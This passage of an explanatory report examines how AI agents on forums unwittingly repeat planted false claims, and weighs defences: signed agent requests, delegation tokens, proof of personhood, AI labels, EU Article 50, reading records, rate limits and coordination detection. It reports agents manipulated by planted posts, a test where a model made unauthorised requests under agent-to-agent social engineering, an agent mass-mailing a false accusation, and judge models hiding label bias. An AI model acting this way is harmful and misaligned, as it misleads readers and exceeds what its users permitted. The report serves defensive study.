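A valid signature proves that someone with the provider's private key signed the request. Meunier and Major point out that it doesn't reveal the agent's operator, and that a harmful or unauthorized agent could also have a valid signature. A dishonest provider can abandon one address and start again at another.

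By default, the signature doesn't cover the body of the request, which would normally contain the text of a forum post. Someone who obtained a signed request could reuse its signature with a different post until the signature expired. Providers can prevent this by also signing a hash of the body, but the draft doesn't require them to.

The explainer *web-bot-auth*, from a personal blog, reports that OpenAI already uses the protocol to sign requests from its Operator agent, that Google is experimenting with signatures, and that Cloudflare, Amazon and Vercel can check them. It gives 30 April 2026 as the deadline for submitting the specifications to the IETF's steering group, but the version that Meunier and Major published in September was still a working-group draft.

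### For whom an agent acts

Web Bot Auth leaves delegation to other systems. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) defines authenticated delegation as letting an outsider verify that the visitor is an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person, and that this person has given it permission for the action.

Many agents log in as their users. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this impersonation and recommends an access token that names both the user and the agent. With such a token, a forum could show which posts an agent wrote and block the agent without closing the user's account.

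Companies have built more detailed credentials for payments. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a Google protocol in which the user's authorisation is a signed mandate tied to the contents of a transaction. A similar mandate for forum posts could cover the exact wording, but the user would have to approve every reply.

Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) reviewed about 80 sources in *AI Identity* and found that OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for granting access to online accounts, handles one step of delegation well but not a chain in which one agent passes work to another. They cite figures showing that only 21.9 per cent of organisations treat agents as having separate identities. They also point out that verifying an agent's identity doesn't guarantee how it will behave. A planted post can change an agent's behaviour without affecting its credentials.

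### Proof that accounts belong to different people

In a proof-of-personhood scheme, an issuer checks that an applicant is a real person who has not enrolled before, for example by examining an identity document or scanning their iris. The issuer then gives the applicant a digital credential. In the more private designs, the person can prove to a forum that they hold a valid credential without revealing their name. The proof includes a code that differs between sites but stays the same on any one forum, so the forum can detect a second account.

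The woman would pass this check, so it would not stop her agent from repeating a false claim. However, it would make the claim harder to plant, because a campaign posing as thirty residents would need thirty people's credentials. Proof of personhood therefore helps most before the agent reads anything, while the campaign is trying to fake a consensus.

A forum for agents could apply the same idea by counting owners instead of accounts. This would matter on a site like Moltbook, which early on averaged about 88 agents per owner, according to *Lessons from Moltbook* (Tran, 2026).

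Campaigns could still buy or borrow verified accounts. If a real person opens an account and later sells it, a check at registration won't detect the sale. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) says that Reddit asks for proof of a human only when it already suspects a bot. It estimates that about 40 cents would buy enough upvotes to bring a planted post into the range that chatbots quote. The estimate uses a seller's advertised price and does not show that the purchase would work.

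### Platform labels

Platforms have concentrated on realistic AI-generated media and invented personalities. At the end of August, Bell (2026) reported one such policy in *Instagram will demote AI-generated influencers if they don't clearly label their account*. On 2 December, Meta announced that realistic AI-generated images, video and audio on Instagram and Facebook must carry a label. *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta will limit the reach of unlabelled material and stop recommending repeat offenders to new accounts. Facebook pages that feature an AI-generated person will carry the label "AI-generated Page".

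These rules would probably not affect the woman's agent, which posts text and doesn't pose as an invented person. X may come closer to covering such agents. Hutchinson (2026), in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*, reported in November that X was testing a system to detect and tag posts that AI may have created. The tag would describe how a post was made, but not who first made its claims.

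### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

European law goes further. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires several kinds of disclosure. The law firm Cobalt notes that the Digital Omnibus postponed other parts of the Act but left this date in place. Of the duties described in the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the following are the most relevant to an agent that posts on a forum.

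| Duty | Who must comply | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious | The system's provider | 2 August 2026 |
| Add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content | The system's provider | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Label AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest | Organisations and people using AI professionally | 2 August 2026 |

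The last duty does not apply if a person has reviewed the substance of the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, and national authorities do most of the enforcement. The Commission published a voluntary code in June to help providers show that they comply with the marking duty. Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) explains that the code combines several kinds of mark, including digitally signed metadata.

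The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) say that providers must design agents to disclose both that they are artificial and on whose behalf they act. The guidelines, which are not binding, explicitly cover AI bots on social networks. A hidden watermark is not enough to disclose that an agent is artificial, because people can't see it. The guidelines suggest that agents could carry verifiable credentials in the EU's planned digital identity wallets.

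If the woman lived in the EU and used her agent only for private purposes, she would be exempt from the duty to label public-interest text. The exemption might not apply if the agent also promoted her shop. In either case, the company that provided the agent would have to make it disclose that it was artificial.

Open-source agents are not exempt, but the providers of separate components are. This could make it hard to decide who is responsible when an owner assembles an agent from OpenClaw and a downloaded model. The private-use exemption covers people who use an AI system but not those who provide one, and such an owner might do both.

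### Whether labels change people's responses

People seem to be about as easily persuaded when they know they are talking to AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports an experiment, run shortly before Article 50 took effect, in which 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. After the conversation, their support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. Support rose by only 6.3 points when participants also saw that the chatbot had instructions to persuade them and to hide this aim.

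Almost everyone in the experiment already knew they were talking to AI, so the label added little. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that labels could be more useful in a feed, where readers may not know what produced a post. An unwitting amplifier could not give the more effective warning. The woman's agent could truthfully disclose its instructions to answer questions about the town, but it could not disclose the campaign's aim, because neither it nor its owner knows that aim.

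Other experiments also found that AI labels had limited effects. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a personal dilemma with a flattering chatbot, and a basic AI label made no measurable difference. Stronger warnings lowered trust in the chatbot but did little to reduce its influence. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) tested a bot in group discussions, which are more like a forum. Labelling it as AI did not significantly change how many different arguments participants expressed.

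Labels can still affect whether people believe a post. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that people in a large British sample rated labelled content as less accurate, and raised the possibility that readers will place more trust in false posts without a label. If honest operators on a forum label their agents and manipulation campaigns don't, readers might therefore trust the campaigns' accounts more.

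### Whether labels change agents' responses

The evidence is mixed on whether source labels bias models. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people and three models to judge comments that contained logical fallacies. They varied whether the labels named a human, an AI or both as the source. The labels biased people's judgments more than the models', which remained fairly stable.

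Models were less consistent when they had to choose between sources or answers. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) tested twelve models and found that several strongly preferred certain sources, sometimes enough to outweigh the content. Telling the models to avoid this preference didn't remove it. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), models that compared answers generally favoured those labelled as coming from an expert, then a human, then a language model, then an unknown source. They almost never mentioned the label when explaining their choice.

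The results may differ because a model can find a logical fallacy in the text itself, while the better of two answers is often less clear. If so, labels could strongly influence an agent that reads an unconfirmed report about the local water supply. A campaign that had bought verified accounts could then be more persuasive because its posts would be labeled as human. But Soffer and colleagues found that models conformed more to a majority described as AI assistants, so the effect may depend on the situation.

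### Tracing the message behind a genuine account

The systems described so far establish the origin of an account, a request or a file, but investigators of an unwitting amplifier need to know where its message came from. The woman's agent has a genuine owner, a valid credential and an accurate bot label even when it repeats a campaign's claim.

A record of everything the agent read before posting could supply some of the missing information. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers record agents' inputs and actions, including how retrieved information influenced their decisions. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a format that stores which pieces of text entered the model's context, rather than everything the agent could have searched. Independent programs also record the agent's actions, so the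 agent's own account of them can be checked.

With such a record, an investigator could trace the woman's reply about the water supplier to a particular thread. If forty agents had repeated the claim and all had read that thread, the thread would be a likely source. But a popular thread might appear in every agent's record, so the investigator would also need to look at agents that had read it and not repeated the claim. The investigator could also rerun the woman's agent with the thread removed from its saved input. Because models don't always give the same answer, this would take several runs with the thread and several without it.

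The record would have to cover the agent's saved notes as well. Longer chains would be even harder to trace. If half of all agents kept records, independently of one another, the chance that all the agents in a chain of three kept them would be 0.5³, or 12.5 per cent. Investigators who reached the original thread would still need the forum's data to discover that one person controlled its accounts.

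If each agent published links to the threads it had relied on, readers could benefit without seeing the full record. Another agent that found the same claim in twenty replies could then see that all twenty relied on one thread and count them as one source.

An agent might not use provenance information well. In *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, Boots (2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-4B, in simulated tasks where another agent tried to make it request an action its user had not approved. Although the software had authenticated every sender, the agent made an unauthorised request in 47.5 per cent of 80 cases. The rate rose to 76.25 per cent when the agent could also see which earlier reports each report came from. It fell to 15 per cent when the software instead supplied checks of the evidence and told the agent to examine what its user had permitted.

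Boots does not establish why the additional information made things worse. A long list of sources may have made the reports look more trustworthy. The test concerned permission for actions, and in this part the agent never accepted an unsupported claim, so the result may not apply to false claims on a forum. The result still suggests that software should use links between posts to count sources, instead of just showing the links to the model.

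### What a reading record would cost in privacy

If the woman's agent fetches 15 posts on each of its 48 daily runs, its record will contain up to 720 posts a day. A personal agent may also read her emails and calendar. The record could reveal her political interests, her customers' details and private messages from people who never agreed to be included.

*Soei* (2026) examined 45 sessions in which a developer had used coding agents and found text that looked like passwords or access keys in 16 of them. A filter that removed sensitive text before saving left no text of this kind. The filtered record of five months' work took up 15.2 megabytes, so storage is unlikely to be the main obstacle to keeping such records. But a filter may miss other private information, such as a neighbour's remark about an illness, because it lacks the recognisable format that access keys often have.

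*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends keeping only what an audit needs and showing different people different parts of the record. Someone affected by an agent's action, for instance, would see only the part that concerned them. For forum posts, the least intrusive record would probably cover only public threads, stay on the woman's computer and delete old entries automatically. She could publish the links behind a reply without revealing what else her agent had read. Investigators would depend on her cooperation, but there would be no central archive of what people's agents read.

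### Anonymity and exclusion

Identity checks can discourage people from speaking openly. A resident who works for the water supplier might want to report a real safety problem under an invented name, possibly with an agent's help. Meunier and Major acknowledge that Web Bot Auth reduces anonymity, and say that an agent that doesn't want to identify itself should not use it.

One answer is to identify the service rather than the person. Meunier and Major advise against keys tied to an individual and recommend keys that represent a company or role. This would protect a large provider's customers better than it would protect someone who runs an agent at home and publishes its key on a personal website. Proof of personhood can also work with invented names, though users must trust the issuer not to keep or leak the information it collected. Under the European guidelines, agents should disclose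 whom they act for, but it isn't clear whether the woman's forum nickname would be enough.

The other main objection is that checks exclude people who lack the right documents or devices, or who refuse a biometric scan. They could also exclude small providers. Otsuka and colleagues warn of a "two-tiered web", in which agents with recognised credentials would have better access than agents without them. Forums could reduce this risk by accepting several kinds of proof, or by letting unverified accounts post but not vote.

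Meunier and Major say that a missing signature is not evidence of bad intent, but they let each website decide how to treat unsigned requests. A forum under attack might block them all. Reddit's approach of checking only suspicious accounts affects fewer people, but a careful campaign could avoid suspicion. The woman's agent would be even less likely to be checked, since its account would look normal while it repeated the campaign's claim.

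## Rate limits, friction and the detection of coordination

A forum that can't identify the source of a claim an agent repeats can still limit how often the agent posts or how far the claim spreads. A rate limit caps how often an account, agent or operator may act in a given time. Its effect on a manipulation campaign depends on what it counts.

| What the cap counts | Effect on a campaign's own accounts | Effect on honest agents that each repeat a claim once |
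|---|---|---|
| Posts by one account | Weak if new accounts are cheap | None |
| Posts by all of one operator's accounts | Strong if the forum knows who runs them | None |
| An agent's own actions, under a limit its operator sets | None | Limits a hijacked agent, but allows a single repeat |
| Copies of one message | Strong if the forum recognises rewordings | Strong if the forum recognises rewordings |

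An agent's owner can also set a limit on how often it acts. In a Discord experiment, an agent called Ash sent a false accusation to its whole mailing list. If Ash's software had allowed only five emails an hour, the message would have reached far fewer people before somebody noticed.

### Moltbook's limits

Zenity Labs ran into two posting limits when its researchers tried to steer strangers' agents on Moltbook. A new account could publish one post every two hours for its first 24 hours and one every half hour after that, or 12 posts on the first day and 48 on each later day. A hundred accounts could therefore publish 1,200 posts on their first day and 4,800 a day from then on.

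A campaign would need far fewer accounts to stay in view. If a post remains among the newest 15 for ten minutes, three established accounts taking turns can keep a post there all day. The campaign would need six accounts if posts last five minutes, and 30 if they last one minute.

Moltbook also suspended accounts that repeated a post or published a very similar one, for 24 hours the first time and a week for each later violation. The two limits slowed learning from live posts, but the researchers got around them by using more accounts and varying what they wrote.

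If the cap had applied to each person rather than each account, one person's hundred accounts would have shared a limit of 48 posts a day. Moltbook promoted a rule of one agent per person, but tied it to email and social media accounts, which are easy to create. A stricter version would need something like proof of personhood.

### The price of another account

The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga, regularly buys fake engagement to see how much of it platforms let through. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes its tests of seven platforms between September and November 2025. The centre published 126 non-political posts from 28 fake accounts and bought likes, comments, shares, views and followers for them. More than 30,000 fake accounts delivered over 100,000 units of engagement.

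| Platform | Price of a fake account, in euro cents | Fake accounts removed after five weeks | Bought engagement still online after four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 71.5 | 96% | 70.4% |
| Bluesky | 11.6 | 55% | 100% |
| Facebook | 8.6 | 39% | 79.4% |
| TikTok | 7.2 | 4% | 68.1% or 83.1% |
| YouTube | 6.7 | 55% | 56.2% |
| X | 1.3 | 82% | 43.4% |
| Instagram | 0.8 | 22% | 84.0% |

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues give two different figures for how much of the engagement they bought on TikTok remained online. With either figure, an average of nearly three-quarters of the engagement they bought across the platforms was still online after four weeks.

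Moltbook asks each owner to confirm an agent with a post on X, so the price of an X account is a rough guide to the price of another Moltbook identity. A hundred X accounts would cost €1.30. IntelEye said that only a tenth of the accounts it bought worked, and at that rate a hundred working accounts would cost about €13. At these prices, a rate limit on each account does little to restrain a campaign that can buy more accounts.

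Platforms removed an average of 50.4 per cent of fake accounts, up from about 13 per cent in 2024. Sellers completed about 76.5 per cent of orders within 72 hours, down from 96 per cent. But an agent that checks its feed every half hour does so 144 times in 72 hours, so it could respond to an inflated score long before the platform acts. VKontakte deleted fake accounts but left their engagement in place. A forum that removes fake accounts should also remove their votes, or the post they promoted will keep its rank.

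### When every agent posts once

Some campaigns post so little from each account that a cap would never affect them. *PromptPasta* (2025), by the security company Alethea, describes a network of at least 400 accounts on X that mostly praised members of the Trump administration. The network published about 390 posts a day over 90 days, or roughly one per account each day. Moltbook's cap would have allowed 400 established accounts 19,200 posts a day, about 50 times as many.

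Caps are even less effective against unwitting amplifiers. Suppose 400 honest agents each repeat the false claim about the water supplier once. Each has used only one of its 48 posts, and each has a different owner, so a cap on operators wouldn't stop them. A cap on accounts would stop them only if it allowed no posts at all.

The forum could instead limit the message's reach by showing only the first few repeats in its feeds, or by showing every repeat to fewer agents. A small reduction can matter because it applies at each generation. In the earlier invented example, each post led to 1.28 more on average, and one planted post grew to about 50 in ten generations. If the forum cut that reproduction number by a tenth, to about 1.15, the total would be about 25.

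A delay before reposting slows the spread of a false claim, though it doesn't change how many reposts each post leads to. If each generation of reposts takes half an hour, ten generations take five hours. Adding a six-hour wait before each repost raises that to 65 hours. In that time, moderators could find the fake accounts, or a resident could post the real test result. The agent's software would have to fetch the thread again before publishing, or the agent would post the same false claim six hours late.

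Research on people supports intervening after they see a false claim and before they share it. *Epidemiological models in health misinformation propagation of Mpox conversations* describes people at this stage as an important group to reach with corrections. Friction before sharing gives them more time to see a correction. For viral posts, the study estimates that the time available is a matter of hours.

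### Friction among people

Garland, Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2026), in *The case against efficiency*, define friction as design choices that make an online action take more effort or reduce its impact. Added effort, such as a prompt to read an article before sharing it, may not work on agents, because they don't get tired or impatient. Reducing a post's impact, such as by spreading it more slowly or to fewer people, should work whether a person or an agent wrote it.

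The best-known example of limited distribution is WhatsApp's cap on forwarding. WhatsApp originally let users forward a message to as many as 256 people or groups at once, but cut the limit to 20 and then to five after false rumours had contributed to violence in India. Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, tested these limits in a simulation based on public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia. A simulated user who shared a message could send it to no more groups than the limit allowed. Every member of those groups then saw it and might share it in turn.

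A limit of five slowed the spread by up to two orders of magnitude compared with 256, but highly viral messages still reached the whole network, partly because users in the basic model never lost interest and a message had unlimited time to spread. Melo and colleagues also tested messages that expired. With a limit of five, a message that circulated for 100 steps still reached more than half of the users, and one that lasted 150 steps was usually shared by almost all of them. Slowing a message helps most if people would soon have lost interest in it anyway. The researchers also suggest temporarily restricting suspect messages and users, especially during elections.

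*Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation* (Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues, 2022) compared caps on messages with action against accounts. The researchers fitted a model to 10.5 million tweets covering 454 bursts of misinformation during the 2020 US election, then simulated what would have happened under different policies.

| Simulated policy | Reduction in posts |
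|---|---|
| Remove all posts on the topic after 30 minutes | 93.8% |
| Remove all posts on the topic after four hours | 55.6% |
| Make the topic 10% less viral after four hours | 45.3% |
| Get people to share 10% less misinformation | 26.4% |
| Ban verified accounts after three separate incidents | 12.7% |

Making a topic slightly less viral achieved most of what removal did after the same delay, and it left the posts online. Platforms would find this easier to justify when they aren't sure a claim is false. However, these results assume the platform acts on every burst of misinformation, and the benefit shrinks greatly if it notices only a fifth of them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that a modest combination of measures, with the virality cut applied to only 5 per cent of content, reduced posts by 53.3 per cent.

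### Simulated campaigns

*Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas* (Lou, Flammini and Menczer, 2019) introduced a simulation, later named SimSoM, to find out which campaign tactics do the most damage. Each simulated person has a short feed of posts from the accounts they follow. At each step, a person either writes something new or reshares a post from the feed, favouring the more appealing ones. Bots add worthless posts and can make them look appealing.

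The quality of what people saw fell sharply once they followed about 1 per cent of the bots. Beyond that point, more deceptive posts did little further harm. Aiming the bots at popular accounts did less harm than spreading them at random, because the worthless posts piled up in a few feeds and many others received few of them.

If the model is right, a platform should focus on keeping campaign accounts out of people's feeds. This is difficult on a site like Moltbook, where agents fetch the newest posts from the whole site, so a campaign can reach them without followers. Moltbook could reserve most of the list of newest posts for established accounts, but this would also make it harder for honest newcomers to find readers.

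Newer simulations use language models to run the campaign. In *Execution and assessment of agentic influence operations in simulated social networks*, Buitrago López, Montoro Aguilera and colleagues (2026) placed hostile accounts in a network of 1,000. These accounts had to make up 30 per cent of the network to reach more than 80 per cent of the other users with a new story, but 4 per cent was typically enough when they boosted a story that was already popular. Boosting changed beliefs only slightly. The comparison is also rough, because each tactic had a different topic.

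In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) simulated campaigns on a larger scale. In their main runs, 1,000 campaign agents among 10,000 ordinary users moved average opinion by 0.13 to 0.34 points on a ten-point scale. The size of this shift depends on the formula they chose to turn exposure into opinion.

Both studies compare campaigns with one another or with no campaign. Neither reports how a rate limit, a delay or a cap on a message would have changed the outcome, and Buitrago López and colleagues leave testing defences to future work. The results from the simulated users of 2026 also don't show whether honest agents would respond usefully to such limits, for instance by dropping a claim when a delay gives them time to see a correction. Researchers could test this by adding a six-hour wait to the HEARTBEAT team's copy of Moltbook and posting a correction after three hours.

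### What X allows

X has some of the most detailed public rules for automated accounts. Its *Automation rules*, updated in April 2026, require written approval before anyone runs a bot that replies with AI-generated text. A bot may reply only to people who have asked for contact or clearly shown that they want it, and only once per interaction. The rules also forbid automated likes, bulk reposts, and near-identical posts from several accounts.

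X also blocks many automated replies through its API. PiunikaWeb's *x api blocks automated spam replies* (2026) reports that the block, introduced in February, covers the free, Basic, Pro and pay-per-use plans for developers. It exempts large corporate customers and public services. According to Dataconomy, a program on a covered plan can reply only if the author of the original post has mentioned or quoted the program's account.

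If the woman's forum adopted these rules, her agent could no longer vote for a planted post, or answer a newcomer's question about the water supplier unless the newcomer tagged it. It could still publish the false claim in its Sunday summary, because X's block doesn't cover original posts. A campaign could also tag the agent to get a reply, much as the fraudsters did with Grok.

The block applies to X's official interface for programs. Some agents instead use a website through a browser, as a person would. X forbids this and threatens permanent suspension, but it can enforce the rule only if it detects that the visitor is a program.

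### How detectors find coordination

Software for detecting coordination compares accounts with one another, since a single post from a campaign may look perfectly ordinary. A typical detector works in four steps:

1. It records what each account posts, when it posts, which links it shares and whom it answers.
2. It scores each pair of accounts by how much these records overlap. Two accounts that share an obscure link within a minute score higher than two that share a popular news story on the same day.
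3. It connects the pairs with high scores and looks for dense clusters.
4. Investigators check the clusters for signs that one person or organisation controls them.

Language models have made it harder to detect coordination by comparing texts. The network that Alethea found posted the same opinion in slightly different wordings, which the company's software had more trouble matching. Other signs revealed the coordination: most of the accounts had been created in batches on the same dates, some shared profile pictures, and nearly all their activity fell on weekdays between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. Eastern time. X suspended at least 70 of the accounts during the investigation.

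Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues likewise recommend looking at timing, relationships between accounts and whole conversations. Olejnik and colleagues warn that a campaign run by AI agents may push one message without reusing any text. Its posts would match only in meaning, which would make them hard to distinguish by content from the posts of many people who simply agree.

### Steered agents that look like conspirators

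Honest agents that have read the same planted thread can match on all of these measures. They may link to the same page, answer the same people and, if they run on the same model, word the claim similarly. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* found that a shared feed alone made agents' wording slightly more similar.

Agents can also reply at nearly the same time. Suppose forty agents check the forum every half hour, starting at random times, and each replies the first time it sees a planted post. Any two of them have a 31 per cent chance of replying within five minutes of each other, since 1 − (25/30)² = 0.31. About 240 of the 780 possible pairs would therefore reply that close together.

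To rule out chance, detectors normally look for accounts that repeatedly act at about the same time. This works less well for agents on fixed schedules. Two agents whose scheduled checks of the forum fall two minutes apart will stay two minutes apart all day, and may answer one thread after another almost together, even if their owners have never heard of each other.

Investigators are less likely to mistake honest agents for part of a campaign if they separate evidence that accounts share an operator from evidence that they read the same posts. Batches of new accounts, shared profile pictures and shared login details suggest a single operator. Similar replies to a thread suggest only that the agents read it. The order of posts also helps, because the campaign's accounts must post the claim before honest agents can repeat it.

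Accounts that disagree with each other may still belong to the same campaign. In the network Alethea studied, some accounts praised the television presenter Rachel Maddow, others attacked her, and one did both. When the US government declined to release a list of Jeffrey Epstein's clients, part of the network defended the decision and part condemned it. Alethea thinks the language models were reflecting what other people were posting. A campaign's agents can therefore drift from its message, and agents unconnected to the campaign can all repeat the same false claim after reading it.

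A campaign could also start a rumour from a single account and let other people's agents spread it. The only cluster would then be innocent accounts. If the forum suspended all of them, it would silence the woman's agent and perhaps miss the account that started the rumour. It would do better to slow the rumour's spread, tell the agents' owners what had happened, and suspend accounts only where it had evidence of common control.

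### What limits cost honest agents

A cap of 48 posts a day would rarely affect an ordinary agent. Limits on how often a single message can be posted can do more harm, because true warnings also spread through repetition. If a council tells residents to boil their water, hundreds of agents may post the notice within an hour. A detector could mistake this for a manipulation campaign, and delaying the notice by six hours would be dangerous.

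The forum could leave the council's original notice at the top of the feed and limit only the repeats, which add little once everyone can see the original. This is harder with an unconfirmed warning from an ordinary resident. A campaign could try to bury a true report by flooding the forum with copies of it to trigger the limit. Moderators would need a quick way to lift the limit.

Some platforms list the kinds of useful automation they allow. X's guidance for developers permits scheduled weather reports, earthquake alerts and sports results, provided the account carries an "Automated" label and names its operator. It also allows separate accounts for different cities if their content really differs. The woman's agent fits these categories poorly, since it mainly answers whatever her neighbours ask.

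Even well-aimed friction deters some people. Garland and colleagues describe how Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, began asking users specific questions when they reported a suspicious person. Nextdoor said racial profiling fell by 75 per cent, but 50 per cent more users gave up before finishing their reports. Some of those reports were presumably worth making. A forum that slows its agents should count the useful answers it loses as well as the false claims it stops.
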